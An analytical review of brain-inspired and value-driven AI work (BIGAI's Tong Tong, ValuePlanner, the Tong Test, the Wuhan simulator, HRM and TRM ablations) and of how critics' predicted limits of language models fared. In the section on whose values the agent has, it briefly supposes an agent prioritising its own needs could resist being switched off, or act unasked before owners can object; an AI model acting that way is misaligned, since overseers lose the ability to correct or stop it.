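In *Brain in a Vat*, Ma, Zhang and Zhu (2023) argue that a language model lacks grounding, the connection between words and the world. They start from a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which someone removes a brain from its body, keeps it alive and wires it to a computer that convincingly simulates ordinary life. Putnam argued that this brain's words would not refer to real things. Its word "vat", for example, would be connected only to signals from the computer. Ma and colleagues think a language model is in the same position because it learns how symbols relate to other symbols.

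Ma and colleagues use the example of a cup to explain what is missing. A cup's use for drinking matters more than its shape. Shape does not define a cup, since a bowl or a dustbin can also be a round container and some teacups have no handle. A child learns what a cup is for by handling cups, feeling their weight and warmth, and drinking from them when thirsty. They conclude that knowledge has to come partly from action, and they quote the Chinese philosopher Wang Yangming, who held that people who "know" but do not act do not yet know.

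Even if Putnam is right about meaning, his point does not limit what a model can do. A system might design a better cup even if its word "cup" does not refer to cups in his sense. The claim that learning requires action is easier to test, and Ma and colleagues cite an experiment from child psychology. Children see a machine that lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are placed on it. They then try combinations to find out which objects are blickets, and those who choose informative combinations do better. In a simplified computer version from 2022, the learning methods of the time, including some based on language models, did worse than a simple search.

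That was reasonable evidence about those models, but developers have since trained language models extensively on the results of their own actions. Another of the paper's experiments provides much weaker evidence. Two GPT-4 sessions, given the opening line "It is hot today", soon did little but thank each other. Ma and colleagues attribute this to a lack of grounding, but it could just as easily come from training the model to be polite and giving it no task.

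Putnam's argument also applies to Tong Tong. Everything the agent perceives comes from a computer, as it does for the brains in Putnam's story, which also eat, work and move around in their illusion. By his reasoning, Tong Tong's word for milk refers at best to simulated milk. Unlike a model trained only on text, the agent gets feedback from its own actions. Ma and colleagues want to add sound and touch to simulated worlds, which would make the feedback richer, but a simulation contains only the physics its programmers put in.

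### From a crooked picture to a plan

He, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Formulation of AGI in the (C, U, V) Framework*, set out the theory behind the agent. Zhu is again a co-author. They describe an agent by three components:

- U is what it can do, a set of skills such as recognising objects, moving around and guessing what other people intend.
- V is what it cares about, a set of value functions such as health, cleanliness and responsibility.
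- C is the cognitive architecture, which selects values and skills and turns them into tasks.

The agent keeps its knowledge of a scene in a parse graph, a network whose nodes are objects or people and whose links are relations, such as "the pot is on the stove". In simplified notation, each cycle of thought has four steps:

selected values = f₁(V, the agent's profile)

selected skills = f₂(U, selected values, scene)

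current graph = f₃(scene, selected skills)

target graph = f₄(scene, selected skills, selected values)

The target graph describes a future state in which the selected values would be higher. A task is the path from the current graph to the target graph. The agent then acts, observes the result, and adjusts how it chooses values and skills next time.

Tong Tong's first public demonstration, in Beijing in January 2024, shows what this could look like in practice. The International Astronautical Federation's *AI child unveiled by award winning Chinese scientist in Beijing* reports that Tong Tong, "when programmed to like things tidy", would straighten a crooked picture frame without being asked. If the frame was too high, the agent fetched a stool. In the framework's terms, the current graph contains a crooked frame, a wall and a stool in the room. The selected value is tidiness, and the target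 graph shows the same room with the frame straight. The agent can't reach the frame from the floor, so the path to the target includes moving the stool and climbing onto it.

South China Morning Post's *World's first AI child unveiled in Beijing by award-winning Chinese scientist* reports that Tong Tong would find a towel and wipe up spilled milk. It also quotes a BIGAI video's claim that the agent "has her own joy, anger and sorrow". Neither the cleaning nor the claim is evidence of feelings, since a value function can produce this behaviour without them.

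In the frame example, Tong Tong chose the task based on a value that a person had chosen. A robot vacuum cleaner also starts work without being told each time. Tong Tong should differ by finding something useful to do in a wider range of situations, but a few prepared scenes can't establish how wide that range is.

He and colleagues also want the agent to grow. Its values should expand from its own needs to relations with other people and then to the good of a group, and each new value should lead it to learn new skills. They write this growth as a differential equation:

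d(C, U, V)/dt = Evo(C, U, V, t)

They analyse three assumed forms of Evo, without specifying it for a real mind, and prove when such a system settles down. In one form, the agent moves steadily downhill on an energy function. These results are standard for equations of this kind, and the downhill case applies equally well to training an ordinary neural network. The proofs therefore give no reason to expect that an agent built this way will reach human-level intelligence.

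The framework also uses large amounts of data. To build the parse graph, He and colleagues suggest combining an object detector with a graph neural network, both trained on large labelled datasets.

### A published agent with a language model inside

The most detailed test of a value-driven BIGAI agent involves ValuePlanner, a system described by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *Bridging Values and Behavior*. The paper does not present ValuePlanner as Tong Tong. The system runs in BIGAI's household simulator, which *TongSIM* (2025) describes as a general platform for training embodied agents, with uses from simple navigation to social simulation.

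ValuePlanner has seven values, adapted from a psychological theory by Shalom Schwartz: bodily security, security of the surroundings, pleasure, stimulation, achievement, stewardship (looking after the home) and enrichment. A fixed set of weights, w, describes how much a particular agent cares about each. The agent tries to maximise

total value = Σ w · ΔVₜ

where ΔVₜ lists how much the action at step t improves each of the seven. With invented numbers, suppose that playing a game adds 4 units of pleasure and cleaning the kitchen adds 3 units of stewardship. An agent with a weight of 0.7 for pleasure and 0.3 for stewardship gets 2.8 from the game and 0.9 from cleaning, so it plays. If the weights are reversed, the game is worth 1.2 and cleaning 2.1, so it cleans. Repeating similar actions earns less and less, which discourages an agent from wiping a clean table all day.

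A language model uses a symbolic description of the home and the agent's condition to propose a list of goals, such as a cup filled with liquid. A critic, also based on the language model, checks how well the list serves the agent's values, and the two revise it over several rounds. A conventional planning program then works out the actions for each goal, or reports that no sequence of actions can reach it. After each success, the language model revises the remaining goals to fit the new situation.

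Zhang and colleagues tested it in ten scenarios that combined five personalities with two starting conditions, such as rested or exhausted. The comparison systems also used language models and received the same descriptions of the values.

| System | Total value | Match with assigned weights | Kinds of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, which decides one step at a time | 7.60 | 0.81 | 7.3 |
| D2A, driven by desires such as hunger | 11.91 | 0.75 | 10.1 |
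| ValuePlanner | 17.08 | 0.80 | 16.1 |
| ValuePlanner without the critic | 12.42 | – | – |
| ValuePlanner without revision while acting | 18.30 | – | – |

ValuePlanner found more valuable and more varied things to do than ReAct, but its behaviour matched its assigned personality no better than ReAct's did. Most of its lead disappeared without the critic, so letting a language model criticise and rewrite its plans seems to be the main reason for its success. Revising the goals after each action reduced failed actions from 5.1% to 3.0% but did not raise the total, which is awkward for a programme that emphasises learning from interaction. The gap between totals of 17.08 and 18.30 means little, though, because the differences between scenarios were large.

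A language model also scored the total value and the match with the weights. These scores agreed well with the value judgements of 13 people.

The home is not a hard test of grounding, because the agent receives facts such as "the apple is on the table" as symbols and doesn't have to recognise an apple in an image. It also doesn't learn new facts about objects. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it couldn't discover that a bowl can serve as a lid, because programmers fixed the rules of its world in advance. ValuePlanner supports the idea that explicit values can organise an agent's behaviour over a long period. But it needs a language model to choose its goals, so it doesn't support Zhu's view that language models are a dead end.

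### The Tong Test

Peng and colleagues propose the Tong Test to measure how close an agent is to general intelligence. It places the agent in a simulated environment with physical objects and other agents, including people who join through virtual reality. A task is a change from one set of states to another, for example from an empty cup to a full one. The platform can generate an unlimited number of tasks by combining objects, people and conditions, although any actual test has to use a finite sample.

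The test has five dimensions of ability (vision, language, reasoning, motor skills and learning) and one of values. Each has five levels. The ability levels draw on milestones in infant development, expert judgement and the history of AI, while the value levels rise from survival needs through emotional and social values to the values of a group. A task can involve several dimensions. Cleaning a table, for example, might need level 2 in vision and values and level 3 in motor skills and reasoning. The agent receives a level in each dimension, based on the hardest tasks it completes.

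To test an agent's values, the platform gives it no instructions. If the agent moves a cup away from the edge of a table, that counts as a sign that it values safety. But it might have moved the cup because it values tidiness, or because its training included similar scenes. Peng and colleagues want to generate new scenes for every test, which would reduce the problem of memorised answers but leave the agent's motives ambiguous.

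They also plan an adapter for systems that lack one of the abilities, such as motor skills, which would fill in for it with the platform's built-in algorithms. More systems could then be tested, but their scores would partly reflect the platform's algorithms.

The paper reports no results. The NESS (2023), a sceptics' organisation, noted that the paper lists features an AGI would have to demonstrate but does not exactly lay out an operational test. Ben Goertzel, quoted in Mindplex's *The Tong test for AGI*, considers standard environments of this kind useful for evaluating unfinished systems, as long as nobody treats them as definitive measures.

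Tong Tong seems to be the only system for which BIGAI has announced a result. On the test, it behaved like a child of three to four, according to the Beijing Municipal Government (2024). The announcement gives an age instead of the six numbers, so it doesn't show whether the agent is better at some skills than others. BIGAI created the agent, the simulator and the test. An outside laboratory could make the result much more informative by running Tong Tong and a current language-model agent through the same new scenes and publishing both sets of scores.

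### Tong Tong in 2026

BIGAI has presented later versions mostly through demonstrations and press reports. In April 2024, *Say hi to Tong Tong, world's first AGI child-image figure* (Yan, 2024) reported that the institute had trained the agent with TongOS 2.0 and TongPL 2.0, the institute's own operating system and programming language. A year later, Zhu's conference abstract still put the agent at the level of a three- to four-year-old child.

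The institute released Tong Tong 3.0 on 29 March 2026. He Liang (2026), in *全球首个通用智能人“通通”3.0版亮相*, puts its mental level at that of a five- to six-year-old. It trains in a simulated "AI town" with more than a hundred indoor scenes and an outdoor city. He Liang reports that it understands complex instructions, plans its own movements, and keeps a consistent set of values through long conversations. The article contains no test scores and does not attribute the new age to the Tong Test, so others cannot check the apparent gain of two years.

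Wu Yu, a BIGAI engineer, told He Liang that people can trace each of the agent's decisions, and that this prevents the hallucinations and contradictions of large models at their source. Traceable reasoning makes errors easier to find but does not prevent them, because an agent can still reason from a false premise. Tong Tong 3.0 can also search the web, read books and watch videos, so some of its facts now come from the same kind of recorded material that language models learn from.

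He Liang's article does not identify the software that produces Tong Tong's conversation. Researchers at BIGAI put a language model at the centre of an agent in ValuePlanner, and fluent dialogue on open topics would be hard to achieve without one. So Tong Tong 3.0 probably uses a large model in some way, but it is unclear from the published descriptions how much it relies on one.

BIGAI also supports companies meant for the era after language models. Caixin's *China’s Strategy to Win the AI Race* (2026) describes a Shanghai incubator that the institute and a local investment firm opened in August 2025. One of its companies is Infiniflow, whose RAGFlow software helps language models retrieve information from documents.

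### Robots with large pretrained models

Recent results suggest that robots controlled by large pretrained models can cope with situations they weren't trained for, which is evidence against the idea that embodiment requires an architecture like Zhu's. The *GR-3 Technical Report* (2025) presents a large vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. Its developers report that the model handles new objects, unfamiliar surroundings and instructions that involve abstract concepts. It can also carry out long tasks with two arms while moving around.

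GR-3 can adapt to a new setting after a few human demonstrations. This is close to what Zhu means by small data, but GR-3 can do it because its developers first trained a large model on a great deal of other data.

By June 2026, developers had gone further in combining language and action. *Cosmos 3* (2026), a talk announcement from Tsinghua University, describes a family of models that process and generate text, images, video, sound and sequences of actions in one architecture. The models' developers claim the best results so far on a range of tests of understanding and generation.

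These systems confirm part of Zhu's argument. Their developers had to add images and records of physical action, because a robot can't learn from text alone how far to close its fingers. But they added this data to large pretrained models, as Tang Jie and Huang Tiejun would have expected, and didn't have to abandon scaling. The robots still follow instructions, so they don't show whether a machine that sets its own tasks needs a separate value system.

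BIGAI also works with physical robots. In March 2026 it presented OmniXtreme, a control method that lets humanoid robots perform backflips and martial-arts kicks with a single algorithm, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Capable of Thomas Flares and Dozens of 'Dynamic Movements'* (2026). In the framework's terms, this impressive motor skill is part of U. It has little bearing on values, because a robot can do a backflip without any reason of its own to do one.

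### The plans for Wuhan

According to Peking University, Zhu wants to progress from single agents to simulated communities, cities and eventually whole artificial civilisations. The first large project is in Wuhan, in central China, where Zhu is chief scientist of an AI institute that Peking University leads. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes the project's "large-scale social simulator", which had reached version 1.0 by October 2024.

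The simulator combines data from individuals, groups and public services, and lets large numbers of software agents interact in a three-dimensional model. Chen Shuo, who heads BIGAI's multi-agent laboratory, said in March 2025 that it builds a virtual society of millions of people and can simulate the long-term effects of different decisions. Zhu said its uses include early warning, managing very large cities and monitoring population flows.

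A separate project in the same development zone supplies AI to local industry. The CAS Institute of Automation, Huawei and the zone began it in 2021, and by September 2024 the city's AI computing centre was reportedly serving 300 companies. The project relies on Zidong Taichu, a large multimodal model with a claimed 100 billion parameters. The more established half of the Wuhan programme therefore uses the technology that Zhu wants to move beyond.

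Hannas and colleagues see the two projects as one plan, in which AI helps to run a city, learns from its inhabitants and becomes more general as a result. They expect the government to extend the plan to the rest of China if it appears to work. One institute does promise to serve "the whole country" from Wuhan, but it is the one led by the CAS Institute of Automation, not Zhu's. The developers' statements are good evidence of what they hope to build, but they include no measurements of whether the simulator predicts how real people behave or whether any AI has become more capable by using it.

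### Whose values the agent has

Zhu presents built-in values as a way to make AI safe. His conference abstract describes how morality and social norms emerge from the framework "as a solution to AGI safety". The basic idea is reasonable, because nobody can write a rule for every situation, but an agent that cares about a child's safety could refuse to hand over scissors without a rule about scissors.

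The agent also needs the right balance between its values. One that cares too much about tidiness might clear away a half-finished jigsaw puzzle, and because it acts without instructions, the owner has no chance to object first. A more serious problem is that He and colleagues expect the agent to value its own needs first and other people's later. This order may describe children well, but a machine with a strong interest in its own survival would have a reason to resist being switched off.

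ValuePlanner gives little information about such conflicts because its agent lives alone. Zhang and colleagues removed Schwartz's category of universalism, which covers concern for everyone's welfare, and merged care for others and obedience to rules into looking after the home. Their experiments test whether an agent can balance rest, pleasure and housework, but not whether it would tell the truth or avoid hurting someone.

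Peng and colleagues suggest several ways to specify values. Programmers can set them directly, for instance by giving human safety a high value, or the agent can learn them from people's preferences and feedback, which developers of language models already use. The clearest advantage of Zhu's approach is an explicit list of weights that people can read and change. But in ValuePlanner a language model determines what "stewardship" means in a particular room, and that interpretation is no easier to inspect than any other language model output.

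Someone also has to set the weights. Peng and colleagues want AI to follow the values of human society and not those of "specific individuals or organizations", but societies disagree. They allow for this by giving each agent its own profile, which can represent an individualist or a collectivist culture. That still leaves the decision to whoever writes the profile. Their examples of group values are democracy, civilisation and the rule of law, which are widely held ideals and also appear on the Communist Party's official list of core socialist values.

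Hannas and colleagues argue that the values in these systems serve partly to advance and protect the Party's priorities. They find it hard to imagine that the Wuhan project will be compatible with Western ideas of free choice and expression. The simulator's stated purposes, which include monitoring and "social governance", solidly support their concern about social control. There is less evidence that Party doctrine motivates the agents themselves, since the values that BIGAI's researchers have published are mostly domestic and personal. A government could also impose its views on a language model through tuning, but an agent that acts on its values without being asked would be a more powerful instrument than a chatbot that only avoids certain subjects.

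According to Hannas and colleagues, Zhu plays down the connection between the simulator and China's "city brain" surveillance systems. He told Yuan that simulators solve a problem for social scientists, who cannot run experiments on whole societies, and can help find forms of government suited to China's national conditions. Testing a policy on simulated people before applying it to real people could prevent a lot of harm. But in his reply to Yuan, Zhu defends the simulator as a tool of government without explaining what would stop a government from using it for control.

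The paper that Zhu wrote with Peng and colleagues proposes a better safeguard than his public statements do. It calls for systems independent of the value-driven AI to restrict the tasks it sets itself and the actions it takes. This implies that built-in values are not enough on their own. The paper does not specify who would control the independent systems.

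## The Hierarchical Reasoning Model: does the brain-like part do the work?

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is a network of 27 million parameters that solves grid puzzles such as Sudoku. Because it is small and its code is public, several groups have retrained it with the supposedly brain-like parts changed or removed. In these experiments, called ablations, researchers remove one part of a system, keep the rest the same, and measure its performance again. This makes HRM a better test of brain inspiration than Tong Tong, which outsiders know mainly from demonstrations.

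HRM comes from Sapient Intelligence, a company based in Singapore with research centres in San Francisco and Beijing. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) has nine authors, of whom six list only Sapient as their affiliation, two list only Tsinghua University, and one lists both. Fortune (2025) reports that the founders were Tsinghua undergraduates and developed HRM at a university laboratory for brain-inspired intelligence. They turned down an offer from Elon Musk's company xAI because, as co-founder William Chen put it, "large-language models have their limitations". The model therefore has roots in Chinese academic research, but it is a company's product and not part of a state institute's programme.

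### Two modules and a loop

HRM runs the same few layers many times. It keeps two internal states, one fast and one slow, and updates them like this, in simplified form:

fast state ← F(fast state + slow state + puzzle)

slow state ← S(slow state + fast state)

F and S are small transformers with four layers each. In the published experiments, F runs twice, S runs once, and the network repeats this cycle once, so one pass uses 6 × 4 = 24 layers. The network reads a complete answer from the slow state and starts another pass from where it stopped. After 16 passes, the puzzle has gone through 384 layers, although the network stores only eight.

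Solving a hard Sudoku takes a long chain of deductions, and a network that runs a few layers once can carry out only a short one. Language models get more steps by writing out their reasoning. Wang and colleagues call this "a crutch" and want the reasoning to happen inside the network.

Training compares the network's answer with the correct one after every pass and updates the weights. Backpropagation follows the error only through the last run of each module and treats everything earlier as fixed, which saves a lot of memory.

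Wang and colleagues justify each of these choices with neuroscience. Higher areas of the cortex work more slowly than lower ones, and the brain has slow theta waves (4 to 8 cycles per second) as well as fast gamma waves (30 to 100). Feedback between areas refines the brain's internal representations. The training shortcut resembles local learning, and the updates after each pass resemble rhythms that control when the brain learns. But they acknowledge in a footnote that the two modules are "conceptual abstractions" that do not correspond to particular brain waves. HRM implements a general idea about how the cortex is organised using standard transformer parts, so it is weak brain-inspired AI.

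The authors also compared the trained network with the brains of mice, using a measure called the participation ratio:

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Each λ is the amount by which activity varies in one independent direction, so activity that varies equally in four directions has a PR of 4. After training on Sudoku, the slow state had a PR of 90 and the fast state 30, a ratio of about 3, compared with 2.25 between higher and lower areas of the mouse cortex. In an untrained network the two states were almost equal, so the difference comes from training. This evidence is correlational, as the paper acknowledges. The slow state also has to represent the answer, which varies from puzzle to puzzle, and that alone might explain its higher PR.

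### The ARC-AGI puzzles and the reported scores

ARC-AGI, begun by François Chollet, is a set of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, up to 30 by 30 cells, in which the same hidden rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The solver then gets a new input grid and two attempts to produce the exact output.

In an invented example, the first input contains a red ring, and the output shows it filled with yellow. The second input contains two rings and a red line, and the output shows both rings filled and the line unchanged. The test input contains three red outlines, one of which has a gap. A person quickly infers that the rule is to fill closed shapes, and leaves the outline with the gap empty.

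Wang and colleagues trained a separate HRM for each kind of puzzle, with about 1,000 examples each, and reported these scores on public test sets:

| Test | HRM | Transformer of the same size | OpenAI's o3-mini-high |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 40.3% | 21.0% | 34.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2, a harder version | 5.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| Very hard Sudoku | 55.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Shortest path through a 30 × 30 maze | 74.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

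"Hierarchical Reasoning Model" claims in its abstract "nearly perfect performance" on Sudoku and mazes from 1,000 examples, but the near-perfect Sudoku result came from a different experiment, with 3.8 million training puzzles. The scores in the table are still remarkable for such a small network. However, HRM differed from the transformer it was compared with in two ways, its two modules and its repeated passes, and either could explain the gain.

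### What happened when others took it apart

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, separated the two in August 2025. Its analysis, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, reports that HRM scored 32% on 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which is lower than its public score but impressive for its size. HRM scored 2% on ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize does not consider meaningful progress.

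The team then replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer with 27 million parameters and kept the rest of HRM's training procedure, including the repeated passes. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about five percentage points of HRM. Even that gap may not be due to the hierarchy, because HRM used more computation.

The repeated passes made a much bigger difference. Going from one pass to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. The passes mattered most during training. A network trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass, even when both used only one pass to answer.

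Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, removed HRM's slow module and gave the fast one eight layers instead of four. The modified model performed as well as the original or slightly better, and its run took 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. Ge, Liao and Poggio work at a brain-research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, so they have no obvious reason to be hostile to ideas from neuroscience. They also point out that HRM's training shortcut closely resembles the way developers train diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step.

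A later experiment supports the same conclusion for Sudoku. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) trained a transformer with one state and repeated passes. It solved 51.4% of very hard puzzles, slightly more than HRM, while a transformer that ran only once solved at most 0.4%. The 51.4% comes from the best of several checkpoints, and the same network fell to 32.6% after another epoch of training, so its small lead over HRM is weak evidence that it is better. That variation is far too small to explain the gap between one pass and many.

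Rodrigues and Kang also swapped HRM's internal states between puzzles while it was running. In Sudoku, swapping in the slow module's state from another puzzle ruined the answer, while swapping in the fast module's state did little harm. In mazes, swapping the fast state destroyed about half of the valid paths, and swapping the slow state hardly mattered until the last pass. If the slow module were a planner and the fast one a worker, as the brain analogy suggests, their roles should not depend so much on the puzzle.

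Repetition is brain-like too, since the cortex is full of feedback loops, but it is also a standard technique in computing. ARC Prize notes that the Universal Transformer, an earlier conventional design, already combined repeated passes with a learned rule for when to stop. Neuroscience may have helped HRM's developers find a good design, which would be a real benefit, but that would not show that the design works because it resembles a brain. A high score cannot show this either, and the ablations supported a different explanation from the paper's.

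### The Tiny Recursive Model

In October 2025, Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More* dropped the biological account altogether. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), from Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal, replaces the two modules with a single two-layer network. The slow state becomes the current answer, and the fast state becomes a set of working notes. The network revises the notes six times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats the cycle.

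With 7 million parameters, TRM scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1, 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 85.3% on the mazes, better than HRM on all three. The ARC-AGI scores are for the public puzzles, and TRM might do worse on hidden ones, as HRM did. A version with 5 million parameters and no attention solved 87.4% of the Sudoku puzzles. ARC Prize (2025) gave the TRM paper first place in its annual awards.

Jolicoeur-Martineau criticised HRM's paper for its lack of an ablation table and published one for TRM. Each row below changes one thing in the Sudoku version:

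| Change to TRM | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| None | 87.4% |
| Separate networks for notes and answer, as in HRM | 82.4% |
| Seven states instead of two | 77.6% |
| One state instead of two | 71.9% |
| HRM's training shortcut | 56.5% |

The most harmful change was the shortcut that the HRM paper describes as more biologically plausible than full backpropagation. TRM sends errors back through a whole round of revisions, which takes more memory but teaches the network much more. The shortcut's mathematical justification assumes that the states have settled at a fixed point, where further updates no longer change them. Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, found that HRM violates this assumption and tends to stop at the first fixed point it reaches, even if that is a wrong answer.

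TRM did benefit from keeping HRM's two states. The reason is practical, since a network that stores only its answer has no record of how it reached that answer. But Rodrigues and Kang's transformer worked with one state, so the advantage may depend on the rest of the design. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) ask how much of TRM's score comes from its architecture and how much from extra computation or task-specific knowledge, as others had asked of HRM. Jolicoeur-Martineau has since co-written a successor, *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (2026).

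### What "small data" means for one kind of puzzle

For Sudoku, HRM's developers turned each of its 1,000 examples into 1,000 more by swapping digits and rearranging rows and columns, which gave about a million training puzzles. All of them have the same rules and the same 81 cells. The trained network can solve new Sudokus, but to learn mazes it has to start again from random weights. People usually need only a short explanation to learn Sudoku, and can then follow a variant with an extra rule.

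For ARC-AGI, HRM trains on the puzzles' demonstration pairs, including those of the test puzzles, and learns a label for each puzzle. At test time it receives the new input and the label, but not the demonstration pairs. The correct test outputs stay hidden, so this is not cheating. However, HRM cannot attempt a puzzle whose label was not in its training data.

ARC Prize measured how much HRM learned from other puzzles. The original training set contained 960 puzzles, including the 400 in the test. Training on the demonstrations of those 400 alone still gave 31%, compared with 41% for the full set. Most of the score therefore came from fitting the test puzzles rather than from a general skill learned on the others. The HRM team told ARC Prize that an earlier version read the demonstrations as part of its input, which worked well with larger datasets but worse with the small ARC set. ARC Prize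 did not check this.

CompressARC, a 2025 system not presented as brain-like, needs even less data. It has 76,000 parameters, starts from random weights for every puzzle and trains only on that puzzle, yet it solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set. Learning from few examples in this sense therefore does not require a brain-like design. This kind of learning also differs from what Zhu Songchun means by "small data for large tasks", since each of these networks does a very small task.

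### A language version

Sapient's main response to the doubts about HRM was to apply the design to language. Sapient Intelligence (2026) launched HRM-Text in May as a "brain-inspired foundation model" that challenges "the LLM monopoly". HRM-Text is itself a language model, trained by backpropagation to predict the next token of an answer. In *HRM-Text*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained the one-billion-parameter model from scratch in 46 hours for about $1,500.

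HRM-Text scored 60.7% on MMLU and 56.2% on MATH, a set of competition math problems. Qwen3.5 2B, a conventional model, scored 64.5% and 34.2%. Qwen trained on 36 trillion tokens, about 600 times as many as HRM-Text, which trained on 40 billion different tokens, or 60 billion counting repeats. But HRM-Text's training text consisted entirely of questions or instructions with their answers. Many of the answers were synthetic, and some came from collections of model-written solutions, from which the team removed the reasoning. Like SpikingBrain, HRM-Text probably owes part of its efficiency to larger models.

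This time the authors published ablations, which give each version the same training computation:

| Version with one billion parameters | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, predicting questions and answers | 40.6% | 35.4% |
| Same, predicting only the answers | 47.7% | 47.0% |
| Same, with attention in both directions within the question | 53.2% | 48.4% |
| Same, with HRM in place of the transformer | 60.7% | 56.2% |

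The two changes to the training method, neither of which is inspired by the brain, added about 13 points on each test. The HRM architecture added about 8. A three-billion-parameter transformer trained with the same amount of computation reached 56.7% on MMLU, which cuts HRM's lead on that test to 4 points.

HRM-Text also did better than other networks that repeat their layers. On DROP, a reading comprehension test, it scored 82.2%, compared with 79.9% and 76.2% for two such designs. A TRM of the same size was unstable in training, and at 0.6 billion parameters TRM needed twice the computation to get similar results. These results are the best evidence so far for keeping two separate modules, although they come from the company that promotes the idea. The team has moved away from the original training shortcut and now sends errors back through as many as five steps.

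The released model is a starting point for developers. Sapient Intelligence warns in *HRM-Text-1B* that the model is not a chat assistant, is weak at programming and gives answers of uneven quality. It is unclear whether the model benefits from the brain-like difference in speed between its two modules, because none of these comparisons includes a version with two separate modules that are updated equally often.

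## Have the predicted limits of language models held?

In January 2025, Hannas and colleagues argued that language models lack a core "reasoning engine" and that there was no theoretical reason to expect one to emerge from better next-word prediction. They attributed the better reasoning of OpenAI's new o1 model to chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, and thought such methods helped without solving the underlying problem. In their view, language models might be good enough for cover letters, travel plans and school essays, where a person can judge the result, but this was far from general AI.

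The Chinese critics also complained about the models' appetite for data and their cost. By December 2026, these predictions had fared very differently:

| Predicted limit | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Weak reasoning | Wrong about performance, though the models still have no separate reasoning part |
| Failure on new kinds of task | Wrong for puzzles and games with fixed rules, undecided for open-ended work |
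| Hallucination | Partly right: some models rarely guess, but leading ones still do so often |
| Need for huge amounts of data | Right about training, wrong about learning a new game afterwards |
| High cost | Wrong about the price of a given ability, right about total computing power |

### Reasoning and mathematics

Hannas and colleagues suspected that the models' high test scores came from matching patterns in text they had memorised. Unsolved problems in mathematics are a good test of this, because a model can't have memorised a proof that nobody has found.

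On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks that each step follows from the previous ones. A fluent but false argument, the typical failure the critics describe, would not pass this check. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct the next day. Alpöge guided the approach, so the result doesn't show what Claude could have done alone, but he says Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

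A single proof is weak evidence of reliability, so a test with many problems is more useful. The research group Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard problems. The best model solved about 5% of them when the test came out in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of a revised version (rounded to 98% in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*).

The critics are still right that language models have no separate mechanism for reasoning. The ability to reason is spread through the same weights that store facts and grammar, and a model uses it by producing tokens. Hannas and colleagues expected this to keep the models from reasoning well, but they do reason well in mathematics.

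Alpöge and Claude still had to find the steps that worked, because Lean only rejects bad ones. This weakens one reply the researchers could make, that Lean served as an external reasoning engine. In their 2025 study, they compared outside programs that make up for a model's weaknesses to the specialised modules of the brain.

Skill in mathematics doesn't guarantee skill elsewhere. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics. In July 2026, the same model scored only 7.8% on a set of simple video games.

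### Learning an unfamiliar game

Those games make up ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026 as the successor to the grid puzzles that made HRM well known. Each game is turn-based and comes without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do, work out the goal and plan a way to reach it. In an invented example, one button rotates a wall, another moves a blue square, and the level ends when the square touches a yellow line. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how few actions it needs.

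People can solve all the games in ARC-AGI-3. Soon after the launch, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to the blog post *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*. ARC Prize's *Results* shows the best score rising to 30% with Claude Opus 5 in July, more than 99.9% with GPT-6 Astra in September, and 100% with GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

The highest scores depend on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Decoder reports that the model's reasoning is lost after each action. The adapted harness uses the developer's memory features, which keep the reasoning between moves and compress the record when it gets too long.

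Suppose the model works out at move 40 that a red button rotates the wall only while the player holds a key. With the standard harness, the model has to write this down or discover it again later, whereas the adapted harness keeps its whole chain of thought available at move 41.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the standard scores of the later models. The first row of the table is from ARC Prize's analysis.

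| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

OpenAI argued in July that the standard harness had hidden what its model could do. ARC Prize replied that it avoids features specific to one company to keep comparisons fair, but it has since decided to publish both scores. The standard harness is better for ranking models and also tests how well a model selects what to remember. The adapted score is more relevant to the critics' prediction, because nobody expects a person to forget their train of thought after every move. Even the standard scores are far above what the prediction implied.

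ARC Prize had also expected models to need many more actions than people, even when they succeeded. GPT-6 Astra with the adapted harness used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 52% fewer on average. The comparison group came from about 500 members of the public whom ARC Prize did not select for skill at puzzles.

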